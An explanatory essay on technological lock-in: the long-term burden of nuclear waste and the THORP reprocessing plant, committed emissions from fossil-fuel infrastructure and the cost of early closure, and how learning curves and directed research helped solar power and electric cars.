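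Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory and strongly supported nuclear power, called it a Faustian bargain in a 1972 article, *Social Institutions and Nuclear Energy*. Nuclear engineers offered an almost inexhaustible source of energy, and in return they asked for "both a vigilance and a longevity of our social institutions" that people were not used to. By vigilance he meant that skilled and careful people would have to run the reactors and handle the waste, and by longevity that such people would have to be there for as long as the waste was dangerous. Weinberg hoped that burying the waste in salt would remove the need for longevity, but he thought that even a salt mine might need some watching to stop people in the future from drilling into it.

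### Where the fuel is now

Finland has come closest to burying its spent fuel. Posiva, a company owned by the Finnish nuclear utilities, has dug a repository called Onkalo more than 400 metres down in the bedrock at Olkiluoto. It plans to seal the fuel in copper canisters, surround them with clay that swells when wet, and fill in the tunnels. The local municipality chose not to veto the project, and parliament approved it in 2001. Posiva has rehearsed the process with dummy canisters. At the end of 2025, Posiva was still waiting for an operating licence, and no country had yet put spent fuel from power stations into a permanent repository.

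In the United States, a 1982 law committed the federal government to start collecting spent fuel by 1998, in return for a fee on nuclear electricity. Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the site in 1987, against the state's wishes, and the Obama administration abandoned the project in 2010. Utilities sued, and the government has paid them more than $10 billion in damages. About 90,000 tonnes of spent fuel remain at dozens of sites. The owners of Maine Yankee closed the reactor in 1997 and finished dismantling the plant in 2005, but the company still exists to look after 60 casks of spent fuel, which costs about $10 million a year.

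Germany chose a salt dome at Gorleben for its nuclear waste in 1977, faced decades of protest and dropped the site from consideration in 2020. A newer law sets a target of selecting a site by 2031, but a 2024 study for the federal regulator found that this might not happen until 2074. Until then, about 1,900 casks of spent fuel and other highly radioactive waste will have to stay in temporary stores, whose 40-year licences begin to run out in the 2030s. The utilities paid about €24 billion into a public fund in 2017 and the state took over responsibility for storage and disposal, so taxpayers will have to cover any costs the fund cannot.

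Germany would have needed a repository no matter when it closed its reactors. The phase-out limited how much waste the repository must hold, which is a modest benefit.

### THORP: a plant that outlived its purpose

Britain took on a further obligation by reprocessing spent fuel, which means dissolving it in acid to separate the uranium and plutonium from the waste. In the 1970s the state-owned British Nuclear Fuels proposed a large new plant, the Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant (THORP), at Sellafield in north-west England. Engineers at the time expected uranium to become scarce and utilities to turn to breeder reactors, which produce more plutonium than they use but need a large stock of it to start. Parliament approved THORP in 1978 after a public inquiry. Foreign utilities, above all in Japan and Germany, signed contracts to send their fuel and paid for much of the construction in advance.

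By the time builders finished THORP in 1992, uranium was cheap and Britain had decided to end its breeder programme. Storing spent fuel in dry casks also cost utilities less than reprocessing it. The government still allowed the plant to open, and it began operating in 1994.

*Entrapment in large technology systems* (Walker, 2000) uses THORP to explain how a technology can survive the loss of its purpose. In a passage quoted by Nuclear Engineering International, Walker rejects the usual assumption that technologies disappear automatically when something better arrives. THORP survived because of commitments that made it hard for any party to withdraw alone. British Nuclear Fuels owed a service to customers who had already paid. Those customers had told their own governments that Britain would take their fuel, and many had nowhere else to send it. The British government had backed the project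 for fifteen years, and cancelling it could have meant lawsuits and disputes with allies.

The £1.8 billion already spent on construction was a sunk cost, but breaking the contracts would have cost more money. By 1993, opening the plant may even have been the cheaper choice for its owner. If so, the mistake was made in the 1970s, when Britain signed contracts that left it almost no way out if breeder reactors did not come into use. Walker concludes that planners should pay much more attention to keeping infrastructure reversible and adaptable.

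THORP ran for 24 years, with a long interruption after operators discovered in 2005 that 83 cubic metres of dissolved fuel had leaked from a broken pipe inside the plant. It closed in November 2018, when the contracts were complete. Britain now has about 140 tonnes of civil plutonium at Sellafield, much of it from an older reprocessing plant. That is more than 17,000 times the 8 kilograms that the International Atomic Energy Agency treats as enough for a nuclear weapon. A factory that was supposed to turn plutonium into reactor fuel worked so badly that it closed in 2011. In January 2025 the government decided to convert the British-owned plutonium into a stable solid and bury it. Producing a material that was meant to be useful has created a treadmill. Until that is done, guards have to protect the plutonium and workers have to repackage some of it, partly because one form of plutonium decays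 into americium, which gives off more penetrating radiation.

### Is the burden really so large?

Supporters of nuclear power reply that the amount of waste is tiny. The US Department of Energy calculates that all the fuel American power stations have used since the 1950s would fit on a football field, stacked less than ten yards high. Coal plants, by contrast, release their carbon dioxide into the air uncontained. Supporters add that a deep repository needs no care once sealed, so Weinberg's long-lived institutions need only last until then. Uranium deposits at Oklo in Gabon provide some evidence for this. They sustained chain reactions for hundreds of thousands of years, about two billion years ago, and the plutonium they produced hardly moved before it decayed.

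This is a strong answer to the claim that people must watch over spent fuel for 240,000 years, but it depends on choosing the right rock. Between 1967 and 1978, German workers put about 126,000 drums of waste less radioactive than spent fuel in a former salt mine called Asse, expecting it to stay there. Water has been seeping in for decades, and the government now plans to bring the drums back up, at a cost of billions of euros. Asse was not designed as a repository, so its failure is weak evidence against Onkalo.

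Finding a place for the waste has been difficult despite its small volume. Finland needed more than forty years of planning, a town that agreed to take the waste, and governments that kept to the same policy. Germany has already closed the reactors that earned the money for disposal, and it may have to guard the casks of spent fuel for another fifty years before it chooses a site.

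## Fossil fuels: plants, institutions and emissions already committed

Burning fossil fuels releases its main waste, about 38 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, straight into the air, whereas spent nuclear fuel is kept in pools and casks where people can monitor it. Coal, oil and gas still supply roughly 80 per cent of the world's energy, although governments have known for decades that carbon dioxide warms the climate. Much of this continued use is explained by fossil fuels being useful and often cheap, and the rest is usually attributed to lock-in.

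### Carbon lock-in

*Understanding carbon lock-in* (Unruh, 2000) described a loop between equipment, firms, users and government. For electricity, a regulator approves a new power station. The bigger system makes electricity cheaper and more reliable, so customers use more of it and manufacturers invent new appliances. This raises demand, and the regulator approves another station.

Firms and regulators also have reasons to stay with familiar technology. American companies funded nearly 90 per cent of their investment between 1952 and 1995 from their own earnings, and a firm that has made its money from coal plants will tend to spend it on more of them. Regulators, who can lose their jobs over a blackout, take little risk by approving a familiar type of power station.

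*Carbon Lock-In* (Seto, Davis, Unruh and colleagues, 2016) divides the problem into infrastructure, institutions and behaviour. Ontario's gas plants are an example of infrastructure. The Canadian province has built or contracted more than 9,000 megawatts of gas-fired capacity since 2006, and WRI's *Breaking Carbon Lock-In through Innovation and Decline* reports that much of this equipment should last 30 years. Gas emits less carbon dioxide than the coal it replaced, but the owners of the gas plants now have a reason to oppose their replacement.

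American road funding shows how institutions can have the same effect. Drivers pay fuel taxes, governments spend the money on roads, and the new roads lead to more driving and more tax revenue. Cement makers, rubber firms, paving-brick manufacturers and motoring clubs all lobbied for the early road programmes. Behaviour can also have this effect. The United States introduced a 55 mph speed limit to save fuel during the oil crises of the 1970s, but repealed it in 1995, and Germans have strongly resisted speed limits on the autobahn.

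Seto and colleagues argue that these kinds of lock-in reinforce one another, so progress against one can increase resistance elsewhere. In an example from WRI, wind and solar power sometimes pushed electricity prices in Germany and Britain below zero. Energy firms and grid operators responded by cutting support for renewables and backing payments for reliable capacity, which favour existing generators. Some of those payments may have been justified, since a grid needs power even when there is no wind or sun.

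### Why old plants survive cheaper rivals

Suppose the old power station in the earlier example, which costs £30 per megawatt-hour to run, burns coal. A clean rival must cost less than £30 to replace that station, but only less than £65, the full cost of a new coal plant, to be built instead of a new one.

| Full cost of a new clean plant, per megawatt-hour | What an investor who needs a new plant builds | What the owner of the old coal plant does |
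|---|---|---|
| £70 | Coal | Keeps it running |
| £60 | Clean | Keeps it running |
| £45 | Clean | Keeps it running |
| £25 | Clean | Closes it |

Between £65 and £30, the clean technology can win every new order without closing a single existing coal plant. Falling solar costs have put many countries in this position. (The comparison flatters solar and wind a little, because a coal plant can produce power on demand.)

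The old plant can lose its advantage even while clean power costs more than £30 per megawatt-hour. A 1-gigawatt plant running at 60 per cent of full output produces about 5.3 million megawatt-hours a year. If it has five years left and new pollution rules require filters costing £500 million, the filters add £19 to each megawatt-hour, ignoring interest. Keeping the plant running then costs £49 per megawatt-hour, so a clean plant at £45 is cheaper. A carbon price can have the same effect. Coal power emits about 0.9 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, so a charge of £20 per tonne raises the running cost from £30 to £48.

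The carbon price needed to displace existing equipment varies widely. Seto and colleagues cite an estimate of up to $100 per tonne for coal plants and more than $1,000 for petrol and diesel cars. Cars wear out much sooner than power stations, but replacing them costs more for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. The estimates are about ten years old, and better batteries have presumably lowered the figure for cars.

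### Counting committed emissions

Committed emissions are the carbon dioxide that existing equipment will emit if it runs for its normal lifetime. For the 1-gigawatt coal plant, the calculation is:

1,000 megawatts × 8,760 hours × 0.6 = 5.26 million megawatt-hours a year

5.26 million × 0.9 tonnes = 4.7 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year

4.73 million × 40 years = 189 million tonnes

An investor who decides to build the plant commits about 189 million tonnes of emissions, unless someone closes it early, runs it less or captures the emissions.

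Steven Davis, Ken Caldeira and Damon Matthews made the first comprehensive global estimate of committed emissions in *Future CO2 Emissions and Climate Change from Existing Energy Infrastructure* (2010). They worked out the ages of the world's power stations, vehicles and factories, assumed that each would run for its expected lifetime, and added up the emissions to 2060. The total was 496 billion tonnes of CO2, with a range of 282 to 701 billion. Existing equipment alone would have led to about 1.3°C of warming above pre-industrial temperatures, so they concluded that the most threatening emissions would come from equipment not yet built.

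*Committed emissions from existing energy infrastructure jeopardize 1.5 °C climate target* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) updated the first estimate with detailed data for 2018. It assumed lifetimes of 40 years for power stations and industrial boilers and 15 years for cars. Fossil fuels had emitted more than 300 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide since the first estimate, yet the emissions still to come from existing infrastructure had grown to 658 billion tonnes because people had built so much more of it. Power stations accounted for 358 billion, industry for 162 billion and transport for 64 billion. Power stations that companies had proposed or begun to build would have added another 188 billion, for a total of 846 billion.

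| | Committed emissions, 2018 (billion tonnes) | Average age of coal plants, 2018 (years) |
|---|---|---|
| China | 270 | 11 |
| India | 57 | 12 |
| United States | 57 | 40 |
| European Union (28 members) | 49 | 33 |

The UN's climate panel gave almost the same central figure, 660 billion tonnes, in its 2022 assessment. The carbon budget, the amount of carbon dioxide people can still emit before warming reaches a given level, has changed more. Tong and colleagues compared their total with a budget of 420 to 580 billion tonnes for 1.5°C. *Global carbon budget* (2026), from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, now puts the budget for an even chance of staying below 1.5°C at 150 billion tonnes, compared with 510 billion for 1.7°C and 1,035 billion for 2°C.

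Fossil fuels have emitted about 300 billion tonnes in the eight years since the 2018 count. Even if all of that had come from equipment in the count, about 350 billion tonnes would remain. This rough estimate is more than twice the budget for 1.5°C, and it excludes anything built since 2018. Existing equipment has therefore made 1.5°C unreachable unless people retire much of it early or remove carbon dioxide from the air on a huge scale. It probably has not done the same for 2°C.

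Trout, Muttitt and colleagues, in *Existing fossil fuel extraction would warm the world beyond 1.5 °C*, estimated that the oil and gas fields and coal mines already operating or under construction would lead to emissions of 936 billion tonnes if companies emptied them. Much of this carbon is also counted in the figure for power stations and cars, so the two should not be added together. Companies also keep opening new sites. Aris (2025), in *Rich nations new oil and gas approvals to breach 1.5°C Paris threshold*, reports a study that found that projects approved in 2022 and 2023 alone could emit more than 24 billion tonnes.

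"Committed" is a slightly misleading word, since nobody has promised to run existing power stations and factories until they wear out. Tong and colleagues' estimates of committed emissions range from 226 to 1,479 billion tonnes, depending on how long the equipment lasts and how much it runs. Changing its lifetime by five years changes the total by 70 to 100 billion tonnes. Changing how much it runs by about nine percentage points has a similar effect, so a country can cut its committed emissions by running equipment less, without closing anything. The low end of the range is probably unrealistic, because many owners would not recover their investment.

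### What early closure costs, and who pays

Suppose a coal plant cost £2 billion to build, and its owner needs 20 years to earn this back and then expects 20 years of profit. If the government closes the plant after 11 years, the average age of China's coal plants in 2018, the owner loses about £900 million of the investment and all the expected profit. If it closes the plant after 30 years, the owner loses only ten years of profit. Seto and colleagues call these losses stranded investment and stranded profit.

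Replacing the old plant costs society the difference between running it at £30 per megawatt-hour and replacing its output at £45. That comes to about £79 million a year, or £17 for each tonne of carbon dioxide avoided. The £2 billion is excluded because it is a sunk cost, and writing it off uses no extra steel or labour. The cost to society is modest by the standards of climate policy, but the question of who should bear the owner's loss remains.

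Tong and colleagues' figures suggest that early closure would be cheapest for power stations and industrial equipment. These accounted for more than three quarters of committed emissions but only about $5 trillion of the $22 trillion that all the equipment was worth. That is roughly $10 of equipment per tonne of committed emissions, compared with more than $200 for transport. The figures leave out the cost of replacements, so they are a better guide to which equipment to retire first than to the total cost.

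In a competitive electricity market, shareholders and lenders bear the loss when a plant closes. Where regulators set prices to cover a utility's costs, customers may keep paying for a plant that no longer runs. Where the state owns the power companies, as it largely does in China, the public bears the loss. Governments often pay owners to avoid a long dispute. Germany, which plans to end coal power by 2038 at the latest, agreed to pay two lignite companies up to €4.35 billion. Miners and plant workers may lose their jobs, and the towns where they live lose tax revenue.

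Unruh saw this as a problem of collective action. The benefits of closing a coal plant are spread so thinly across the world that few people will campaign for it, while much of the cost would fall on a few well-organised companies that can afford to resist.

### Does lock-in explain too much?

Carbon lock-in can seem to fit any outcome, because a country that stops burning coal can be described as having been locked in until then. Goldstein and colleagues note that it is often hard to tell whether writers are using the term as a theory or just as a description. Unruh called lock-in persistent rather than permanent and thought it could only delay the replacement of fossil fuels. But he did not say how long the delay would last, so almost any delay is consistent with his account.

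Price is a simpler explanation for much of the inertia. In 2000 solar power cost several times as much as coal power, so one hardly needs lock-in to explain why few utilities bought it. Unruh's evidence for lock-in is better on saving energy. A British government study in 1980 found cost-effective ways to use 20 per cent less energy for the same economic output. A second study in 1990, after the country had made those savings, found that another 20 per cent was available. Many economists reply that the savings must have hidden costs, such as managers' time, or firms would already have made them. Unruh accepted that systematic research had not settled the question.

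The loop explains why people use more and more electricity, but not why that electricity comes from fossil fuels, since a regulator could keep the loop going by approving wind farms. Existing plants, the firms' skills and the people whose income depends on them tie the loop to coal. Researchers can measure each of these separately and use them to make predictions. For example, if coal persists because old plants are cheap to run, a moderate carbon price should close many coal plants quickly and have much less effect on petrol cars.

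### Britain's exit from coal

Britain is a good place to test this. The world's first public coal-fired power station opened in London in 1882, and Britain's last, Ratcliffe-on-Soar in Nottinghamshire, closed on 30 September 2024. Most of the decline took only a few years, with coal's share of the country's electricity falling from about 39 per cent in 2012 to 22 per cent in 2015, 9 per cent in 2016 and 2 per cent in 2019.

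In 2013 the British government added its own carbon charge to the price of European emission permits, and in 2015 it raised the charge to £18 per tonne. This added about £16 per megawatt-hour to the cost of coal power and about £7 to that of gas power, which emits less than half as much. Britain already had gas plants with spare capacity, so the two fuels competed on running cost alone. The £9 difference, together with a fall in gas prices, was enough to make gas plants cheaper to run than coal plants. This switch fits the prediction, and so does the fact that most drivers kept using petrol and diesel cars despite fuel duty of 58 pence a litre, equivalent to about £250 per tonne of carbon dioxide.

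But Britain is a much weaker test of early retirement. Ratcliffe had been running since the late 1960s, and most other British coal plants dated from the 1960s and 1970s, so they had reached or passed the 40-year lifetime that Tong and colleagues assume. European pollution rules required owners to fit expensive filters or close by the end of 2015, and several chose to close. Political resistance was also weak by then. The miners' union had lost its major strike in 1985, and the last deep coal mine shut in 2015. China's plants are far younger, and its coal industry employs millions of people.

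Gas still supplied more than a quarter of Britain's electricity in 2024. Drax, once the country's largest coal plant, now burns wood pellets, and scientists dispute how much that helps the climate. Britain showed that a rich country can give up coal power within about a decade if it has other power stations ready. It has not yet had to close many gas plants before the end of their working lives.

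### Emissions and coal building now

Global emissions from fossil fuels are no longer growing quickly, but they have not clearly peaked. Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects 38.2 billion tonnes for the year, including cement, a fall of 0.4 per cent. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) gives the uncertainty range as a fall of 1.5 per cent to a rise of 0.6 per cent, so emissions may not have fallen. Oil emissions are down 1.9 per cent, largely because the Iran conflict closed the Strait of Hormuz, while coal emissions are up 0.6 per cent. Including deforestation and other land-use change, total emissions are heading for a record 43.3 billion tonnes.

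SEI's *Breaking the habit of fossil fueled development* lists sudden shocks, such as the 1973 oil embargo, among the things that can break carbon lock-in. Global emissions data give little reason to rely on them. Fossil emissions fell by 1.5 per cent in the financial crisis and by 5.7 per cent during the pandemic in 2020, but rose to new highs after both. A shock leaves most of the equipment in place, and people use it again when the crisis passes.

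Slower changes look more promising. CSIRO reports that 40 economies grew while significantly reducing their fossil emissions between 2016 and 2025, compared with 22 in the previous decade. Solar power, wind power and electric vehicles now prevent about two thirds of the extra emissions that rising energy demand would cause, but the remaining third is enough to stop emissions from falling steadily.

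Companies are still building coal plants. Global Energy Monitor, which tracks them individually, counted about 44 gigawatts of new coal capacity in 2024 and about 25 gigawatts of closures. China also began building almost 95 gigawatts that year, the most since 2015. Seto and colleagues estimate that every 6 gigawatts of new coal capacity commits the world to about a billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions. On that basis, the Chinese projects alone would add about 16 billion tonnes, a tenth of the remaining carbon budget for limiting warming to 1.5°C.

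The real figure could be much lower if the new plants mostly serve as backup when wind and solar output is low. China's coal emissions are on course to rise by just 0.3 per cent in 2026, so the additional plants have not led to a matching increase in coal burning. The risk is that their owners, who have loans to repay, will press the government for more running hours.

*IEA: Fossil-fuel use will peak before 2030* (Evans and Nam, 2025) reports that coal use is at or close to its peak if governments carry out their stated policies. But IISD, a Canadian think tank, reports that governments now plan to produce more coal up to 2035 than they were planning in 2023. The Energy Transitions Commission finds that additions of fossil-fuel power capacity in the United States rose by 71 per cent in 2025–26, and that data centres caused the largest part of the increase.

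### What remains after emissions stop

The carbon dioxide already in the air would remain a problem even if every power station and car stopped emitting tomorrow. This is lock-in of consequences, which works differently from lock-in of equipment.

Warming from carbon dioxide roughly stops when net emissions reach zero, meaning that people remove as much as they emit, because two slow processes nearly cancel out. The oceans and land keep absorbing some of the carbon dioxide, which lets more heat escape to space. But the deep ocean takes up less heat from the surface as it warms, which tends to warm the air.

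The evidence for this balance comes mainly from models. In 2020 Andrew MacDougall and colleagues compared 18 models in which carbon dioxide emissions stopped abruptly after causing about 2°C of warming. Fifty years later, the temperature change ranged from −0.36°C to +0.29°C and averaged −0.07°C. Scientists are therefore fairly confident that past carbon dioxide emissions would not cause much more warming after emissions stopped, but they are less sure whether the temperature would drift slightly up or down. Thawing permafrost, which many of the models leave out, could add to the warming. Among other pollutants, methane breaks down in about a decade, so ending methane emissions would cool the climate, while ending coal use would also remove sulphur particles that now offset part of the warming.

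In 2009 Susan Solomon and colleagues calculated that temperatures would not fall significantly for at least a thousand years after carbon dioxide emissions stopped. Between about 15 and 40 per cent of the carbon dioxide that people emit stays in the air for more than a thousand years. Sea levels would keep rising for centuries, because ice sheets and the deep ocean respond slowly to warming.

The UN's climate panel estimates that each 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted warms the world by about 0.45°C, with a likely range of 0.27°C to 0.63°C. The 1-gigawatt coal plant would therefore add less than a ten-thousandth of a degree over its whole life. Closing it early would prevent the warming from its remaining emissions but would not reverse the warming it has already caused.

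To undo warming, people would have to remove carbon dioxide from the air. At 0.45°C of warming per 1,000 billion tonnes emitted, cooling the world by a tenth of a degree means removing about 220 billion tonnes, nearly six years of current fossil emissions. New forests absorb a substantial amount, but the Global Carbon Project finds that they offset only about half the emissions from permanent deforestation, and fires can release the carbon they store. Newer methods, such as machines that filter the air, remove less carbon dioxide in a year than fossil fuels emit in 30 minutes, and at that rate would take about 100,000 years to cool the world by a tenth of a degree.

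## Solar power and electric cars: a new technology gains the advantage

Increasing returns helped keep coal plants and light water reactors in place, but they can also help a new technology. Solar power is now cheaper than power from new coal plants in much of the world, and electric cars outsell petrol cars in China. Both technologies were at first too expensive for ordinary buyers, so somebody else had to pay for early production.

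### How the learning curve works

In the earlier example of a 20 per cent learning rate, a device costs £100 after the first thousand units and £100 × 0.8^n after n more doublings of production.

| Doublings | Units produced so far | Cost of the next unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | £100 |
| 1 | 2,000 | £80 |
| 3 | 8,000 | £51 |
| 5 | 32,000 | £33 |
| 10 | 1,024,000 | £11 |

Ten doublings cut the cost to about 11 per cent of its starting level. The first few doublings need very little production, so even a small market can lower the cost substantially.

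Suppose an established rival costs £20. The new device matches that price after about 148,000 units, by which time its buyers have paid about £1.3 million more than they would have paid for the rival. Later buyers save more than that over the next two doublings. But none of those savings go to the early buyers, so few people will buy early unless they have a special reason to.

Economists call this relationship Wright's law. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) describes a test of it on 50 technologies. Researchers made about 6,000 forecasts from dates in the past, each up to 20 years ahead and based only on the data available at the time. The errors were about as large as the method had predicted.

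This does not prove that production causes costs to fall. When output grows at a steady percentage each year, time and the number of doublings increase together, so it is hard to tell from the data whether costs fell because producers gained experience or because of research that would have happened anyway. Most technologies don't become much cheaper, and nuclear power became more expensive. Fossil fuels are on a treadmill, because better drilling and mining have only made up for the loss of the easiest deposits. After inflation, their prices are about the same as 140 years ago.

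### Who paid for the early solar panels

Bell Laboratories unveiled the first silicon solar cell in 1954. It turned 6 per cent of sunlight into electricity. A one-watt cell cost $286, so powering a home would have cost about $1.4 million, according to *A Tale of Two Technologies*, a 2018 Breakthrough Institute essay. In the 1950s the American government spent less than $1 million a year on solar research and over $2 billion on civilian and military nuclear research, in 2017 prices.

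The space race gave solar cells their first real market. A satellite's batteries ran out within days, so its owners would pay almost any price for solar power. The American satellite Vanguard I carried solar cells in 1958, and over the next decade the space programme supported a market worth $5 million to $15 million. In the 1970s panels also powered telephone equipment in the Australian Outback and oil rigs in the Gulf of Mexico, where sending someone to change a battery was expensive.

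Japan began a large solar research programme after the oil shock of 1973, and its electronics firms put small cells in pocket calculators. In 1994 the government started paying about half the cost of panels on house roofs, and it reduced the subsidy as prices fell. Ten years later Japanese firms were making about half of the world's solar cells.

Germany then created a mass market. Its Renewable Energy Act of 2000 guaranteed owners of new panels about 51 euro cents per kilowatt-hour for 20 years, several times the market price of electricity. The world had a little over 1 gigawatt of solar panels at the time. That capacity doubled five times in a decade, reaching about 40 gigawatts by the end of 2010, nearly half of it in Germany. German electricity customers funded the guaranteed payments through a surcharge on their bills, and the state is still paying for panels that people installed at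 2010 prices.

Chinese companies used money from foreign investors and cheap loans from state banks to build factories for the German market. In 2011 a surge of Chinese panels cut prices by about a third. Many American and European manufacturers went bankrupt, and the Chinese firms also lost huge sums. China now makes more than 80 per cent of the world's panels and installs more of them than any other country.

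Nobody planned this sequence. The space programme wanted working satellites, Japan wanted to import less oil, Germany's Greens wanted an alternative to nuclear power and China wanted an export industry. If Germany had passed its law ten years later, solar power would probably have become cheap later too.

### Why research follows past research

Increasing returns come from research as well as production. Researchers build on earlier work, so a field that is already ahead can attract most of the new effort. Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012) modelled this in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, for an economy that uses clean and dirty energy. Each scientist in the model works on whichever kind of energy they expect to be more profitable. Each success improves a machine by a fixed percentage, so a success is worth more when the machine is already good.

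Three things determine which field pays better. Scientists gain from working on the more advanced machines and from having a larger market, and both usually favour dirty energy. They also gain from a higher price, which favours the scarcer clean energy. If scientists are equally likely to succeed in either field, the combined effect is roughly

profit from clean research / profit from dirty research = (C / D)^((1 − α) × (ε − 1))

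C and D are the productivities of clean and dirty machines, and α is the share of income spent on machines, which Acemoglu and colleagues set at one third. ε (epsilon) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily buyers can swap one kind of energy for the other. If ε is 3, a 1 per cent rise in the relative price of dirty energy raises the ratio of clean to dirty use by about 3 per cent.

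When ε is 3, the exponent is 4/3. If clean machines are half as productive as dirty ones, clean research earns about 40 per cent as much as dirty research, so without a subsidy all the scientists work on dirty machines and the productivity gap widens. A subsidy that multiplies the profits of clean research by slightly more than 2.5 would move them to clean machines. The necessary subsidy shrinks as clean machines improve, and it is no longer needed once they have caught up.

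Clean technology takes longer to catch up if the government delays action. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the favoured technology improves by 2 per cent a year. At that rate, clean machines that start half as productive as dirty ones take 35 years to catch up. If the government waits ten years while dirty machines go on improving, clean machines then take 45. In one version of the model, where clean and dirty technologies are very close substitutes and the discount rate is very low, a ten-year delay does as much harm as a permanent 8.5 per cent cut in consumption.

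Temporary support is enough only if clean and dirty energy are close substitutes (ε of at least 1.5 in this model). If ε is between 1 and 1.5, research can shift to clean machines, but a growing economy still uses more dirty energy each year, so the government has to intervene permanently. If ε is below 1, the economy needs both kinds of energy together, and only an end to growth prevents disaster.

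The outcome therefore depends on the elasticity of substitution between clean and dirty energy, which Acemoglu and colleagues did not estimate. They tried values of 3 and 10, reasoning that users don't care where energy comes from as long as it can be stored and transported. Storage matters a great deal for solar power because panels generate no electricity at night. Cheap batteries are a clean technology themselves, and they also raise the elasticity by making solar power a better substitute for coal.

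In the model, a government also does better by combining a carbon tax, which reduces emissions now, with a subsidy to redirect research. In one case, relying on the tax alone would mean setting it 40 times as high at the start.

### A test on car patents

In *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016) looked for the same pattern in the car industry. They collected only patents that inventors had obtained in all three of the United States, Europe and Japan, which leaves out most trivial ones. They counted patents on electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as clean, and those on internal combustion engines as dirty. The main analysis followed 3,412 firms and individual inventors from 1986 to 2005.

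Aghion and colleagues used fuel prices as a stand-in for a carbon tax. Countries tax fuel differently, and a firm that sells mainly in America has little reason to care about a tax in Germany, so they gave each firm its own fuel price, an average of national prices weighted by where the firm had filed patents before 1986. A firm with 20 patents in the United States and 10 in Germany would get an American weight of two thirds, before an adjustment for the size of each economy. This let them compare firms as well as years, which mattered because many other things changed along with the price of oil.

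| A 10 per cent increase in | Change in clean patents | Change in dirty patents |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel price | about +10% | about −6% |
| The firm's own past clean patents | +3% | no clear effect |
| The firm's own past dirty patents | +1.4% | +5.6% |
| Other firms' clean patents where its inventors work | +2.7% | −0.9% |
| Other firms' dirty patents where its inventors work | −1.7% | +1.5% |

The results fit the model well. Firms tended to continue with what they had done before, and their neighbours' research pushed them the same way, but higher fuel prices could redirect them. Experience with engines helped a little with clean inventions, so the two fields were not completely separate.

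Government research subsidies for clean transport had no clear effect, which fits the model less well because subsidies are its main tool. *Policy-Induced Innovation in Clean Technologies*, a later study by Rozendaal and Vollebergh, used patents from 2000 to 2016 and found that emission and fuel economy standards reliably encouraged research on zero-emission cars. Patents are also a poor guide to which inventions will succeed. Many of the clean patents were for hydrogen fuel cells, which still power very few cars.

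### Why electric cars lost to petrol

In 1900 American factories made roughly 1,700 steam cars, 1,600 electric cars and 900 petrol cars. Twenty years later petrol cars had almost the whole market. Economists often explain this as lock-in. In a 1994 article quoted on the economics blog Mereconomics, Schot and colleagues wrote that petrol looked the least promising of the three in 1895, but took the lead through a series of circumstances, after which the others could not catch up.

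Some of those circumstances are well known. Drillers struck a huge oil field in Texas in 1901, and petrol became cheap. Ford introduced the Model T in 1908 and kept cutting its price, while a good electric car cost several times as much. In 1912 Cadillac replaced the hand crank with an electric starter, which removed one of the main reasons to prefer an electric car. Most farms had no electricity, but any village shop could sell petrol in cans.

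A simpler explanation is that the batteries were inadequate. A lead-acid battery of the time stored perhaps 25 watt-hours per kilogram, so 400 kilograms of battery held about 10 kilowatt-hours. Thirty kilograms of petrol hold about 360 kilowatt-hours. An engine that wasted 85 per cent of this still delivered 54 kilowatt-hours, more than five times as much as the battery, and the driver could refill the tank in minutes.

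Lead-acid batteries still store only about 30 to 50 watt-hours per kilogram after a century of mass production. Nearly every petrol car built since the 1920s has carried one to start the engine. This mass market makes them an unusually good test of whether batteries would have improved if more people had bought electric cars, as supporters of the lock-in story could argue. Thomas Edison also spent years developing a nickel-iron battery for cars, which was better in some ways but expensive.

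Infrastructure probably mattered more in towns, where drivers made short trips. In a 2021 study of thousands of early American car models, Josef Taalbi and Hana Nielsen concluded that many more makers would have chosen electric cars if power grids had spread 15 or 20 years earlier. Electric taxis and delivery vans might then have lasted. Long-distance driving on lead-acid batteries seems much less likely, even with earlier grids.

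### How electric cars came back

The battery that made electric cars practical came from outside the car industry. Sony began selling lithium-ion batteries for video cameras in 1991, and they were later used in laptops and mobile phones. Buyers of these devices would pay a high price per kilowatt-hour because each device needed so little storage, much as satellite owners had paid high prices for solar cells. Tesla's first car, in 2008, ran on more than 6,800 small cells of the kind used in laptops. Governments then supported demand for the larger batteries that cars needed, through Chinese subsidies, Norwegian tax exemptions and Californian sales requirements.

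The average price of a lithium-ion battery pack fell from well over $1,000 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to $108 in 2025, according to surveys by the research firm BloombergNEF. The price of a 60-kilowatt-hour car battery therefore fell from over $60,000 to about $6,500. Electrek (2026) reports that China made more than 80 per cent of the world's battery cells in 2025.

People bought over 20 million electric cars in 2025, 20 per cent more than in 2024, according to the International Energy Agency's *Global EV Outlook 2026*. About a third of these were plug-in hybrids, which also have a petrol engine. The mix of cars on the road changes much more slowly than the mix of cars sold.

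| | Electric share of new cars, 2025 | Electric share of all cars on the road |
|---|---|---|
| World | 25% | about 5% |
| China | almost 55% | about 13% |
| Europe | 28% | about 5% |
| Norway | about 97% | more than a third |

Growth in electric car sales has been less steady in 2026. Down To Earth's *Electric vehicle sales projected to reach 23 million globally in 2026* (2026) reports that 3.9 million were sold worldwide in the first three months, about 8 per cent fewer than a year earlier. War in the Middle East then pushed up fuel prices, and sales in the second quarter were 35 per cent higher than in the first. The IEA's *Quarterly sales of electric cars break records in several key markets* (2026) projects that electric cars will make up 29 per cent of new cars this year. Sales in China have stopped growing, but electric cars should still make up more than 60 per cent of the country's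 shrinking car market.

In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, a technology that has caught up no longer needs support. Electric cars have not reached that stage everywhere. The United States ended its tax credits for them in September 2025, and sales in the next three months were 45 per cent lower than a year before. Part of this drop came from people buying early to get the credit, but New Zealand's sales also fell by 70 per cent in 2024 after its government ended a discount. In Mexico, however, cheap Chinese imports have brought the average battery car down to the price of a conventional one, according to the IEA. Drivers in countries that keep such imports out with tariffs have to wait longer for the same prices.

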